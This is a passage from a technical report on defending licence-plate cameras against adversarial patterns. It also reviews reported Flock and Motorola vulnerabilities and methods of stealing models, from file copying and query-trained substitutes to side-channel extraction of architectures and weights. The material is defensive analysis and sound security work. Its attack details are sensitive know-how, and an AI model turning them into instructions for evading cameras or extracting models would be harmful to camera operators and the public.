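| PatchCleanser, strongest version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 476 ms |

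The fastest version of PatchCURE, a certified defence, is almost as fast as an undefended model. But it loses more than five percentage points of normal accuracy, and its guarantee covers fewer than half the images. Xiang and colleagues leave testing on small edge devices to future work.

The results are worse for digits. On photographs of house numbers, a slower version of PatchCURE had 95.7 per cent normal accuracy but only 33.8 per cent certified accuracy. Masking part of an object usually leaves other clues to what it is, but masking half of an 8 may leave something that looks like a 3.

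Saxena and colleagues found the same problem with road signs. PatchCleanser certified only 4.8 per cent of signs with a normally trained ResNet-50, and no speed-limit signs with a smaller network. When a mask covers the digits, signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the networks on signs covered by the defence's own masks raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0 per cent. Normal accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1 to 93.7 per cent.

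The retrained network with the defence was 85.7 per cent accurate against actual digital patches. The researchers computed those patches without taking the defence into account, so a better attack might do more damage. The network's accuracy against the strongest possible patch of that size must lie between the certified 60.0 per cent and the measured 85.7 per cent.

Plates would probably be harder to certify than signs. A sign's shape or border may help to identify it when a mask hides the symbol, but the other characters on a plate rarely determine a hidden one. Every character must also be correct, so if each of seven characters had an independent 60 per cent chance of certification, only 2.8 per cent of plates would be certified.

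The guarantee wouldn't cover SPAR either, because it applies to one small square patch. SPAR's visible rim surrounds the plate and has nearly the same area, so a square mask large enough to hide the rim would also hide the plate. The patterns in CIAplates could cover up to 6.2 per cent of the plate, more than the 2 or 2.4 per cent in these tests.

Newer methods don't yet solve the time problem. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masking and reports 75.5 per cent certified accuracy on everyday images, compared with 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the same figure for PatchCleanser. But one round isn't necessarily less work, as the *CertMask* formula gives 1,176 masks for that test, which would take 5.9 seconds at 5 milliseconds each.

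CertMask's voting rule also needs independent checking. In that test, at least six masks hide any patch completely. If the masked copies disagree, the software returns a class that appears exactly six times. If no class does, it returns the most common one. If a patch left seven copies classified correctly and gave all the rest the same wrong class, the software would return the wrong class. The guarantee holds only if the proof rules out this case.

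Laboratory certification also doesn't guarantee the reading of a particular picture from the road. It starts with a clean image and its correct label, but on the road it isn't known whether the image has already been altered. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *MRCert* that earlier masking defences can't certify an image that already contains a working patch, even if they recover the right answer. Their method certified 35.1 per cent of such images in a test with small patches, but it uses combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks there are 66,711 such combinations, far too many for a roadside computer to try on each vehicle.

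These defences are designed for models that classify whole images, whereas a plate detector must also locate objects. ObjectSeeker extends masking to detectors. For each of a series of lines across the image, it masks one side and then the other, runs the detector on each masked version and combines the boxes. If a patch hides an object, the object may reappear in a version where the mask covers the patch. This protects against missed objects but not against false detections or misread characters, and it requires running the detector many times.

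### Running expensive checks less often

A camera could read every frame normally and run slower checks only on the sharpest picture of each vehicle. If ordinary work leaves 20 milliseconds free per frame, the camera can complete a 180-millisecond check over nine frames, or 0.3 seconds. It keeps the picture, so it can finish the check even if the car has left.

Average traffic leaves enough time to run either check on every vehicle. The stolen Flock camera logged a vehicle every 26 seconds, so a PatchBlock check lasting 0.32 seconds would occupy the processor for about 1.2 per cent of the time. Testing all 666 mask combinations would take 3.3 seconds per vehicle, or about 13 per cent of the time. At rush hour, with cars two seconds apart, the shorter check would still finish before the next car arrived, but the longer one would create a backlog.

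A server can do more work than the camera. If each PatchCleanser check takes 476 milliseconds, one graphics card could run about 181,500 a day, enough for every vehicle at 55 cameras as busy as the Flock unit. But the camera must send pictures that might otherwise have stayed on the device, and a broken connection delays the result. An operator could reduce both problems by sending only the plate crop and deleting it after the check.

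Checking only low-confidence reads would miss many attacks, because a computed pattern can produce a wrong number with high confidence. Checking every hot-list match would prevent some false alerts but wouldn't find a wanted car whose plate the camera had misread. The camera should therefore also check vehicles whose reads disagree and a random sample of the rest. It needs a limit on the number of checks, or an attacker could overload it with suspicious plates.

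### Voting across frames

Combining several reads of the same vehicle takes almost no extra computing time once the software has linked them. Suppose that each read has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and errors are independent. A majority of five reads is wrong when three, four or five are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or 5.8 per cent

With nine reads, the figure falls to 2.0 per cent. The true benefit may be greater, because random errors usually produce different wrong numbers. If three wrong reads all differ and two correct reads agree, choosing the most common number still gives the right result.

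However, voting leaves the error rate at 20 per cent if all five reads are right or wrong together. Real errors fall between these extremes. Suppose the software always misreads the plates of 10 per cent of cars, and each read of the other cars has an independent 11.1 per cent chance of error. The average error rate is still 20 per cent per frame, but the majority of five reads is wrong for 11 per cent of cars.

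A pattern fixed to the car appears in every frame, so it causes largely the same errors in each one. Voting across frames therefore helps more against blur, passing shadows and brief flashes of light than against a well-made adversarial rim around the plate.

The software can make errors less similar by choosing frames taken at different distances and with different exposures. Five nearly identical frames give little more information than one. The software should also record disagreement between reads, not only the winning number. If a car produces eight reads of one number and seven of another, the operator needs to know that the result was close.

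### Checking the number against other evidence

Cross-checks compare the number with information that the pattern may not have changed. Each one misses some attacks and may require more personal data.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Extra data and privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate format | Impossible combinations | Wrong but valid numbers, and clones | None |
| Make and colour against registration | Numbers that belong to different-looking vehicles | Clones of similar vehicles; vehicles missing from the register | Vehicle description and a register search for each car |
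| Visible against infrared picture | Patterns that appear in only one kind of light | Clones, and patterns that work in both | A second picture, possibly showing people |
| Two different plate readers | Patterns that fool only one model | Patterns that transfer, and clones | No new data on the camera; a second copy if the other model runs on a server |
| Neighbouring cameras | Impossible journeys and numbers that change along the road | Cars that pass only one camera, and errors that all the cameras share | A history of movements, including those of innocent drivers |

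The format check is fast but weak. In a British plate with five letters and two digits, at most 58 per cent of single-character substitutions keep letters and digits in the right places, so random errors are quite likely to pass. An attacker can also choose a valid number, as Jiamsuchon and colleagues did with Thai plates.

Checking make and colour is more useful because it also detects many clones. But if the software or register were wrong about even 5 per cent of cars, a camera that recorded 3,300 vehicles a day would flag 165 innocent ones. If one car in 10,000 had an altered or cloned plate, such a car would pass the camera only once every three days. A mismatch therefore justifies holding an alert for checking, but it is not evidence that the driver has done something wrong.

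An operator can limit the loss of privacy by having the register return only whether the description matches, since the camera doesn't need the owner's name or address. The server could also run this check only on hot-list matches, though it would then miss most disruption attacks.

Comparing visible and infrared pictures is promising because a pattern in coloured ink may disappear under the infrared lamp. It is less useful at night, when the visible picture may be too dark to read, and it adds at least one more read per vehicle. An attacker who knew about both cameras could also look for materials that worked in both kinds of light.

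A second plate reader gives limited protection because alterations that mislead one model can also mislead another. Shrestha and colleagues tested EasyOCR, a separate text-recognition program, on characters they had altered to mislead a different network. EasyOCR's accuracy was 29.2 per cent, close to the original network's 24 per cent. A second model is more useful if its training data and design differ from the first's, but it takes additional memory and processing time.

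Comparing reads from different cameras can reveal a cloned plate. If the same number appears 50 kilometres away ten minutes later, the car would have had to travel at 300 km/h. This check intrudes on privacy the most because the system must keep ordinary reads to compare them. Keeping them for an hour instead of a month would still catch many impossible journeys without building a long history of each driver's movements.

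### What compression changes

Manufacturers often compress models so they run faster on small computers. Quantising stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. Pruning removes weights or whole groups of features that contribute little to normal results. Neither method is a dependable defence against patterns computed to cause misreadings.

The weighted-sum example for fast-alpr's detector shows why rounding alone is unlikely to stop an attack. Rounding each of the detector's 442,368 inputs to one of 256 levels between −1 and 1 would typically move the score by about 0.0015, because the rounding errors mostly cancel out, whereas the computed attack pattern moved it by 4.4. A real network also rounds its inner values, so the example is only an illustration.

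The effect of pruning is harder to predict, because it may remove features that an attack exploits or leave the network more dependent on the few that remain. Compression can also make a model look more resistant to attack in testing than it is. Rounded values change in steps, which can stop the usual gradient calculation from finding an adversarial pattern, but an attacker may still be able to compute one on the uncompressed model and use it against the compressed one.

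Testers should attack the exact model installed on the camera, using patterns computed on both the original model and the compressed one. A certificate for the original model doesn't apply to the compressed one, because compression may change some of its answers on masked images. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining PatchCURE with compression and pruning, but they did not measure the effect on its certified accuracy.

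### A layered design for a plate camera

A practical design would run fast defences on every frame and reserve slower ones for a few pictures. The table gives times where they have been measured or can be calculated from the earlier arithmetic.

| Layer | When it runs | Extra time | Tested on plates against altered images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered plates | Before installation | None per frame | Yes, but only on digital images of separate characters |
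| Removing everything outside the plate | Every frame | Not measured | No known test |
| Limiting feature size | Every frame | Probably small; not measured | No known test; researchers used everyday images |
| Format check and voting | Each read, then once per vehicle | Well under 1 ms | No known test of voting; attackers have produced valid wrong numbers |
| Infrared and visible comparison | Once per vehicle | About one more read | No known test |
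| Make, colour and journey checks | On the server | Doesn't delay the next frame | No known test with computed patterns |
| Patch removal or a 36-mask check | Selected vehicles, in spare time or on a server | About 180–320 ms or more | No known test; researchers used objects, people and road signs |

The layers that run on every frame would probably run in time on the Qualcomm chip, but a Raspberry Pi 5 may not have enough time left for them. It could process 15 frames a second instead of 30, which would give it 67 milliseconds per frame and still provide about eight frames of a car at 100 km/h. That is enough for a useful vote, but the camera would have fewer chances to get a sharp picture.

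When the checks disagree, the software should keep the original read and mark it as uncertain. Replacing it with the most plausible number could turn a failed read into a false record. The server can delay an alert for a second or two while it runs a slower check, since this doesn't stop the camera from reading the next vehicle's plate.

After the make and colour check, which also helps against cloned plates, an operator's next priority should be training the recognition model on altered plates. This adds no processing time, and it is the only defence here with even limited test results on plate characters.

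## Opened, stolen and exposed cameras

Researchers and hackers have opened several plate-reading cameras and published what they found inside. Others have reached live camera feeds without a password. They all used simpler weaknesses, such as passwords written into the software, and didn't need a computed adversarial pattern. Some weaknesses exposed a single camera, while others put many at risk.

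### Jon Gaines's findings on Flock devices

According to a timeline on the website SimeonOnSecurity, the security researcher Jon Gaines began finding flaws in Flock's devices in late 2024. In November 2025 he published a white paper with 51 findings on plate cameras, gunshot detectors, a roadside computing box and Android apps.

Several findings concerned debug access, which engineers use to control a device while they develop or repair it. In *Federal Insecurity*, van Pelt describes two ways into the devices, by cable and over Wi-Fi. Jalopnik reports that the Wi-Fi route took less than 30 seconds and let Gaines install any software.

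The devices also contained hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys written into the software and therefore included in every copy. Some data was unencrypted. Privacy Guides' *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras*, which summarises a video about the research, adds that without a mobile signal the cameras would join any Wi-Fi network with a name they recognised. They also sent login details unencrypted, so somebody near the pole could intercept them without touching the camera.

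A public register gives each such flaw a CVE number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. The table draws on three entries republished by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE: *CVE-2025-47822* (2025), *CVE-2025-59409* (2025) and *CVE-2025-59407*.

| Record | Affected devices | Weakness | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-47822 | Flock plate readers with firmware up to and including 2.2 | Poorly protected debug interface on the chip | 6.4, medium |
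| CVE-2025-59409 | Falcon and Sparrow plate readers with one named firmware build | Wi-Fi credentials in cleartext | 7.5, high |
| CVE-2025-59407 | Falcon and Sparrow readers and Bravo computing boxes with one version of an app | Private key supplied together with its password | 9.8, critical |

CVELogic, which tracks such records, counts 15 for Flock products, of which four concern plate-reader firmware.

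Flock rated the flaws much lower. Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), an advisory dated 5 May, described the first group of flaws as "not material" and low in severity. In *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, Castaldo (2026), Flock's security chief, called all the findings legitimate but low in severity. On the register's scale, low severity ends at 3.9, and all three scores in the table are above that.

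Much of the disagreement is about how close an attacker has to be. Version 3.1 of the scoring formula gives network access a weight of 0.85 and physical access a weight of 0.2. A flaw that gives complete control without a password or unusual conditions scores 9.8 over a network, but 6.8 if the attacker must touch the device. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-59409* (2025) lists the Wi-Fi flaw as exploitable over a network. That rating is debatable, since Wi-Fi has a short range and somebody must first extract the credentials from a device. If the flaw were scored as needing physical access, its score would fall from 7.5 to 4.6, which is still medium severity.

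Exploit Intel also partly supports Flock's view that exploitation is unlikely. It lists no known exploitation of the Wi-Fi flaw and an estimated probability of only 0.04 per cent. But such estimates rely largely on attacks detected by network monitoring, so they would probably miss an attack by someone who climbed up to a camera.

### What Flock fixed

Public records don't fully show which flaws Flock has fixed. In the May 2025 advisory, the company saw no need to repair cameras already in use, but promised software updates and better factory settings starting that quarter. Ten months later, Castaldo wrote that Flock had already known about every finding and had either fixed it or scheduled work on it for 2025. He didn't say which had been fixed.

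MITRE's *CVE-2025-47819* (2025) covers the same debug weakness in gunshot detectors "before 1.3", which implies that version 1.3 fixed it. The plate-reader record covers versions up to and including 2.2 and doesn't identify a fixed version.

van Pelt, a fierce critic of the company, writes that Flock hadn't confirmed fixes for many of the flaws by November 2025 and had confirmed that some remained. Have I Been Flocked's *Trust Me, Bro* says that the flaws were still there a year after Gaines reported them. Both articles come from the same campaigning website, so they aren't independent confirmation.

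The security firm Bishop Fox tested Flock's plate cameras, other hardware, cloud systems and source code between January and March 2026. According to Flock Safety's *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, Flock fixed both critical findings and all seven rated high, and Bishop Fox verified the repairs. Flock had fully fixed 13 of the 16 medium findings and partly fixed two more. The outside check makes this better evidence than a general assurance. But the totals cover products from phone apps to drone software, so they don't show whether the repairs included Gaines's findings on plate cameras.

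Castaldo also disputes that Gaines's camera was typical. He says Flock had never supplied it to a customer and it had never received the updates that a camera installs when it registers with the company's cloud. He also says Gaines acquired it illicitly, but according to Jalopnik, Gaines bought it second-hand online.

Privacy Guides reports that pictures from factory testing were still on the camera, which suggested that Flock's cameras don't delete images. If Castaldo is right about the updates, this evidence is weaker, since a camera that deletes images after uploading them would keep any it had never uploaded. His explanation accounts less well for the credentials, because Flock had put them into software intended for working cameras. Settling the matter required a camera that had been in service.

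### The camera that stegan0gram took from the roadside

The hackers' collective stegan0gram provided the roadside camera that 404 Media and WIRED analysed, and had copied nearly all of its storage. The transparency group Distributed Denial of Secrets released the files on 16 September 2026, the same day as the joint analysis. *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials* (Lee, 2026) gives the camera's probable location as Wauwatosa, a suburb of Milwaukee.

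Constantin (2026) reports in *Why just destroy them* that a key on the unencrypted part of the storage opened another area, which held much of the camera's video and many still images. Encryption offers little protection if a thief takes the key along with the data. However, it did keep much of the most sensitive storage locked.

The hackers could open 27,321 short video clips. If each clip shows one vehicle, that is equivalent to more than half of the 50,200 vehicles in the camera's logs. According to TechSpot, the logs also recorded that the camera had taken 1.6 million images, many of which may no longer have been on the device. TechRadar's *Hackers find huge security flaw in Flock’s surveillance cameras* overstated the loss by saying that the hackers extracted 1.6 million images.

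Even so, the clips contradict what Flock had told its customers. In its May 2025 advisory, Flock said that a person with physical access couldn't reach footage because it stayed on the device only briefly after upload. According to TechRadar, Flock had also denied keeping decryption keys on its devices. This camera may have been faulty and failed to delete files as intended, since its storage was full and it had logged thousands of errors. But in that case, Flock's assurance depended on software that could stop working without anybody noticing.

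### What Micah Lee found in the software

Lee, a journalist and programmer, examined the published files and found that the camera ran Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017 and stopped supporting in 2021. Flock had built this version of the system on 5 June 2025, but its security patch level was dated 5 June 2018. The kernel, the core of the operating system, was also from 2017 and was 69 releases behind the last one in its series.

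On that basis, Lee thinks the camera was probably vulnerable to two publicly known flaws, one in its graphics driver and one in the way the kernel handles network connections. Either would let an ordinary app take full control of the device. Fixes have existed since May 2021 for the first and December 2018 for the second. Lee did not have a camera and tested neither attack.

Lee's inference depends on version numbers, which Castaldo had offered an explanation for six months earlier. Flock uses a version of Android that Qualcomm adapts for its own chips. When official support ends, Flock writes the security patches itself, which is called backporting. A backported fix doesn't have to change the patch date that the system reports, so an old date doesn't prove that a particular fix is missing. The published files include the kernel, so a specialist could check for at least one of the two fixes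 without a camera. Until somebody does, Lee's evidence gives strong reason for concern but doesn't demonstrate a working attack.

Nineteen of the camera's 20 Flock apps used the same software library, which contained a hard-coded key. When the camera needs new login details, it sends this key to a Flock server and identifies itself by its hardware address, which isn't designed to be secret. Lee concludes that anyone with the key could "presumably" request the login details of any Flock camera. He also found this camera's login details in cleartext.

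Lee didn't try the key or the login details, because connecting to Flock's servers with them would be illegal. The evidence therefore doesn't establish Hackaday's claim that the key gives access to any Flock camera. The server might apply other checks, or Flock might already have withdrawn the key. It is also unclear how much an intruder could do with one camera's login, which might let them upload images but not search the database. Only Flock can lawfully answer these questions.

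Flock's statement to 404 Media and WIRED didn't answer the claims. The company said that it took security seriously, had received no report through its disclosure process and lacked enough detail to assess the claims. The last point was reasonable before publication if reporters had given Flock only a summary, but it became less persuasive once anyone could download the files. The statement mentions no fix. A month earlier, Flock had announced new ways to report vulnerabilities and changes to data retention, but ASIS International's *Clocking Flock* describes these as features of Flock's database product, and many of them depend on customers to enforce them.

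If Flock withdrew the shared key immediately, cameras that needed new login details might be unable to get them. To avoid this, the company would first have to get a replacement to every camera, including those with poor connections, and the old key would remain usable in the meantime.

### Camera feeds open to the internet

In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras were accessible online without a password, so an attacker didn't need to physically locate one. OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) dates the coverage to 22 December. Condor cameras can turn and zoom to follow people, and reading plates isn't their main purpose.

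Anyone who found one of these feeds could watch live video, download 30 days of recordings, read logs and change settings. A reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. The YouTuber Benn Jordan, who discovered the exposure, said he had used the footage and other public information to identify particular people.

Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025), published the next day, said that the fault affected a very small number of cameras and no plate readers, and that the exposed interface didn't allow control of the camera. This doesn't necessarily contradict 404 Media, because someone might be able to change a camera's settings without being able to turn or zoom it.

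Castaldo later explained that a mobile network company had moved some cameras from a private network to the public one, which exposed an interface that technicians used for repairs. The interface had no login because Flock expected only a technician beside the camera to use it. Flock and the network company reversed the change, and Flock added a username and password as well as a system to detect similar mistakes.

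Castaldo also argued that viewers saw only what they could have seen from directly under the camera. That is true of any single moment of live video, but a person on the pavement can't watch 60 places at once or look back over the past month.

Motorola Solutions, another large supplier, had a similar problem with cameras that do read plates. Matt Brown, a security researcher, bought a Motorola Reaper HD on eBay and found that anyone on the same network could watch its video without logging in. He then found many of these cameras on the public internet. PC Perspective's *Motorola Automated License Plate Recognition Cameras Aren’t Just For Law Enforcement Anymore* (January 2025) reports more than 150, and 404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool* reports roughly 170 unencrypted streams.

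These streams were more useful for tracking than ordinary video because they included each vehicle's plate number and description. Will Freeman, who runs a public map of plate cameras, wrote a program that recorded this information in a spreadsheet with timestamps. He pointed out that ten such cameras at strategic points in a city would reveal people's regular movements.

Motorola said it had stopped selling the model in June 2022, that some customers had changed their network settings, and that it was working with them to restore the recommended configuration. It also promised a firmware update. The customers' changes explain how strangers reached the cameras, but not why the cameras sent video to anyone who connected. 404 Media notes that the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and University of Arizona researchers had already found hundreds of exposed plate-reader streams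 in 2015.

### Seven flaws in a Motorola plate reader

An earlier Motorola case provides the clearest public account of a plate reader's flaws and the manufacturer's response. *Motorola Solutions Vigilant License Plate Readers*, an advisory published on 13 June 2024 by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, covers seven flaws in the communications box of a fixed reader. The Michigan State Police reported the flaws, which affected all versions up to 3.1.171.9.

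| Access needed | Weakness | Score | Motorola's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Changed start-up settings bypass the login | 4.6 | Protected the settings; promised secure boot for autumn 2024 |
| Physical | Credentials and other data in cleartext on the disk | 6.8 | Encrypted whole disks where possible, otherwise only criminal-justice data |
| Physical | Sensitive data, including the hot list, unencrypted | 4.6 | Removed the hot list from the device |
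| Physical | Credentials in logs that free tools can decode | 6.8 | Deleted the logs |
| Nearby | Hard-coded password for a hidden wireless network | 8.0 | Fixed on all affected systems |
| Local login | Default password for the camera's operating system | 7.8 | Fixed on all affected systems |
| Network | Logged messages that an attacker could send again to the server | 8.8 | Deleted the logs and changed the software |

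CISA knew of no public exploitation of these flaws. The list of fixes comes from Motorola itself, but it is specific enough for a customer to check. Flock's public statements include no comparable list for the Gaines findings.

A flaw that requires physical access can also affect people far from the camera. Unencrypted customer data scored only 4.6, but a thief who copied a hot list would learn which vehicles the police were looking for, and someone on the list could then change cars.

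### One camera or the whole fleet

The cases differ most in what they reveal about cameras that the attacker never touched.

| Case | About the camera itself | About other cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Gaines's Flock devices | Stored images and full control | Credentials and a private key in software that other units also used |
| Camera taken by stegan0gram | 27,321 clips, logs and detection models | A shared key that might unlock other cameras' login details (untested) |
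| Flock Condor | Live video and 30 days of recordings | The same fault on at least 60 cameras |
| Motorola Vigilant | Hot list, credentials and other stored data | A hard-coded wireless password |
| Motorola Reaper HD | Live video and plate reads | The same missing login on roughly 170 streams |

The clips from the Wisconsin camera show traffic at one place, and stealing them required a separate climb. A secret that all cameras share changes the risk, because the attacker needs to open only one of them, and can choose the easiest to reach. If N cameras are in service and each has an independent chance p of somebody opening it and extracting its secrets in a given year, the chance that this happens to at least one camera is

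1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the yearly probability p that thieves open a given camera is only 1 in 50,000, and the fleet has 100,000 cameras. On average, thieves would then open two cameras a year. If each camera has its own secrets, the expected yearly loss is two cameras' worth of data. If all the cameras share one secret, there is an 86 per cent chance each year that thieves open at least one camera and obtain a secret valid for the entire fleet. A severity score doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't count how many devices share a secret.

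Even if each camera has its own password, a flaw found in one unit probably exists in others running the same software version. Someone who finds such a flaw can also study the detection models at leisure, but if the flaw works only by cable, they still have to reach each camera to use it.

### Does needing physical access make a camera safe?

In its reply to the white paper, Flock Safety (2025) said that exploiting the flaws would require physical access and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". The May advisory had also noted that the cameras are usually on poles, several feet above normal height. Van Pelt answers that an attacker can reach them with a ladder and learn to use debugging tools from official documentation and short online videos.

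van Pelt has the better argument about knowledge. Only the first person to find a flaw needs to understand the hardware well, because everybody else can follow instructions. stegan0gram said that it was publishing its method so that others could copy it.

Mounting a camera high on a pole gives it little protection on a public road, where nobody guards it and a person in a high-visibility jacket may look like a technician. Protesters have damaged or destroyed some of Flock's cameras. People can also buy a discarded camera, as Gaines and Brown did, so they don't need to reach a mounted one.

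An attack that requires physical or local access can also become possible remotely when the network changes. The Condor repair interface was meant for a technician at the site, but a change by a mobile network company exposed it to the internet. Brown's first finding on the Reaper HD required access to a private network, but he then found cameras that their owners had put on the public internet. A manufacturer that leaves out a password because an attacker would have to be nearby is relying on every later network change being made correctly.

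Keeping footage on a device only briefly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Van Pelt points out that an attacker who can install software could keep using the camera and its network connection to collect new images instead of searching for old ones. The operator may not notice, since the camera stays on its pole and keeps working.

The need for physical access limits an attacker when cameras don't share secrets. If opening and altering one camera takes half an hour, altering 1,000 takes 500 hours, not counting travel, and every visit risks arrest. Somebody on another continent can't do it at all. Stealing a camera also interrupts its contact with the server, which gives the operator a chance to cancel its login details before the thief extracts them.

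This makes opening cameras a poor way to follow one person across the country, unless a shared key works as Lee suspects. A stolen police login would be more useful. Jalopnik reports that Jordan found an apparent offer of such accounts, with "nationwide access", on a Russian-language forum, though nobody has publicly confirmed that they worked. Flock is also right that stegan0gram didn't break into its cloud, where the company keeps most of its records.

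The reassurance therefore has some value for a camera that stores little, has its own credentials and can't be altered without the operator noticing. The Wisconsin camera didn't meet the first two conditions, because it held thousands of clips and most of its apps contained the same key.

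## Copying the model and making copies harder

A thief who opens a camera can take its models as well as its pictures. A competitor with a copy saves the cost of training, and an attacker can use one to privately test adversarial patterns on the same model that will later process pictures of his car. The easiest method is to copy the model's file. An attacker who can't get the file can train an imitation on the model's answers or, with far more work, try to reconstruct the model from the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it runs.

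### Copying the file

WIRED was able to run the detection models from the stolen Flock camera on its own footage, according to Digital Trends. Either nothing tied the files to the camera's hardware or any such protection was easy to bypass. WIRED and 404 Media found no plate reader among the files.

Researchers have counted unprotected models in phone apps, which are much easier to collect than roadside cameras. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a survey in which 41 per cent of apps with machine learning didn't protect their models at all. Protection often failed too. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) reports triggering the machine-learning functions of 29 apps with protected models and extracting models from 18. The paper gives this as 66 per cent, although 18 out of 29 is 62 per cent. In all, 347 apps used the same models and protection as those 18, so one extraction could expose many products.

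Later tools, such as DeMistify, automated the extraction of models from phone apps. *NeuroDeX* reports that DeMistify successfully ran 82.73 per cent of the models. Some developers compile a model into machine code so that a thief finds no standard model file to load. *NeuroDeX* describes a tool that reverses this step, which several earlier projects also tried to do.

None of these figures covers plate cameras. But the stolen Flock camera ran Android, so some methods developed for phone apps might work on similar devices.

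### Imitating a model through its answers

An attacker who can't get the file may train a substitute, a model of his own that imitates the original. He sends pictures x₁ to xₙ to the original model f, records the answers and adjusts his own model g to make this total as small as possible:

L(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + … + L(g(xₙ), f(xₙ))

Here L measures the difference between the two models' outputs. The attacker can then look for pictures on which the substitute has low confidence, send those to the original and train the substitute again. He never learns the original's weights, and his model may have a different design.

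Researchers judge a substitute model by its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, and its fidelity, the share that match the original's, including its mistakes. Suppose the original misreads five plates out of 100 and the substitute misreads five different ones. Both are 95 per cent accurate, but their readings match on only 90 plates. High fidelity on whole plates is difficult because one differing character is enough to make two readings differ. If the two models' readings match on 98 per cent of characters and the differences are independent, they match on about 87 per cent of seven-character plates.

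No known study gives a query count for copying a plate reader, but a rough calculation shows how the minimum depends on what the reader returns. A text answer of seven characters, each one of 36 symbols, carries at most 7 × log₂ 36 ≈ 36 bits. The full grid of 252 probabilities carries up to 2,016 bits if the service reports each one with 8-bit precision. A model with a million independent 8-bit weights contains 8 million bits, so an exact copy would need at least 221,000 text answers or about 4,000 full grids. The true numbers would be higher because most answers are predictable. A substitute model can need far fewer, since many different sets of weights give almost the same answers.

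Exact copying through queries has worked only on fairly small, simple networks, usually ones that calculate with 64-bit precision. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that these methods don't apply to the larger 16-bit image networks they studied. Somebody who tries to copy a plate reader's model by querying it should therefore expect only an approximate copy.

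Training a copy on a plate-reading model's answers saves an attacker less work than it would in many other fields. Attackers can read the plates in photos themselves, or generate images of plates whose text they already know, and train a competent model on those. They need the original model's answers only to copy its particular mistakes.

A passing driver doesn't learn what a pole camera read, so the public gets almost no answers to use in copying its model. A car park that displays each plate number at the barrier reveals one answer per visit. At one visit every five minutes, day and night, collecting 10,000 answers would take about 35 days. A recognition service that accepts ten pictures a second would supply them in about 17 minutes.

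An attacker can collect training data from a badly configured camera without querying the model. The exposed Motorola streams carried both video and plate numbers, so anyone who recorded them was collecting images labelled with the plate reader's own output. If each of the 170 streams had captured vehicles at the same rate as the stolen Flock camera (50,200 in 21 days), together they would have supplied about 406,000 labelled examples a day. There is no sign that anyone trained a substitute model on them.

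A service can limit the number of queries and reveal less in each answer. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) say in *Kraken* that rate limits, coarser outputs and deliberate noise all affect attacks of this kind. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attacker would need ten days to make 10,000 queries, or one day with ten accounts. Hiding the probabilities hurts honest users more, because they need them to decide which reads to check. As a compromise, the service can label each character as low, medium or high confidence, which adds at most 11 bits to the 36 bits of text.

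### Reading the architecture from a chip's emissions

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions change with the calculations it performs. An attacker who measures these side channels may learn a network's architecture (the type, size and order of its layers) or its much larger set of weights. Reports of successful "model extraction" can refer to either.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered model architectures from the Google Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks on small devices. They removed the cooling fan and heat sink from a development board and used a motorised table to move an electromagnetic probe over the chip until they found the strongest signal. An oscilloscope then recorded the emissions while the chip ran the unknown model.

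Their software identifies one layer at a time. It runs a test model for each of about 5,500 combinations of layer type and settings, and compares each model's emissions with the recording. It keeps the closest match and moves on to the next layer. Testing two layers together would mean about 30 million combinations.

Each layer takes about three hours. At that rate, the 28-layer classifier MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days, and the 242-layer object detector EfficientDet-Lite0 about a month. The software was 99.91 per cent accurate on average across 18 models. In one of its few errors, it counted 963 nodes in a layer that had 965.

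That accuracy refers to the architecture settings, and the attack recovered no weights. Kurian and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers fed into any layer that combines two outputs. A wrong guess didn't disrupt identifying later layers, but it would leave a mistake in the recovered design. The attacker must also run his own test models on the same kind of hardware, though he can buy a development board for this chip.

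Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker with other attacks, though it doesn't give them a working plate reader. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, describes an attack in which the attackers identified the architecture from emissions and then trained a substitute through queries. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used emissions and timing to identify architectures on a graphics processor. According to Kurian and colleagues, that method works only if the attacker already knows that the target is one of a set of candidates.

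### Reading the weights

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards. A network layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products to a running total. An attacker who knows the current total and the next input can work out the new total for each possible weight and predict how many bits will change.

Suppose the total is 6, or 0110 in binary, and the next input is 1. A weight of 1 would make the total 7, or 0111, which changes one bit. A weight of 2 would make it 8, or 1000, which changes three. A single noisy recording can't reliably show which weight is right, but over many recordings with different inputs, the predictions for the correct weight should match the measured signal best.

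The main results came from EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier, to which the researchers had given random weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Weights and biases recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
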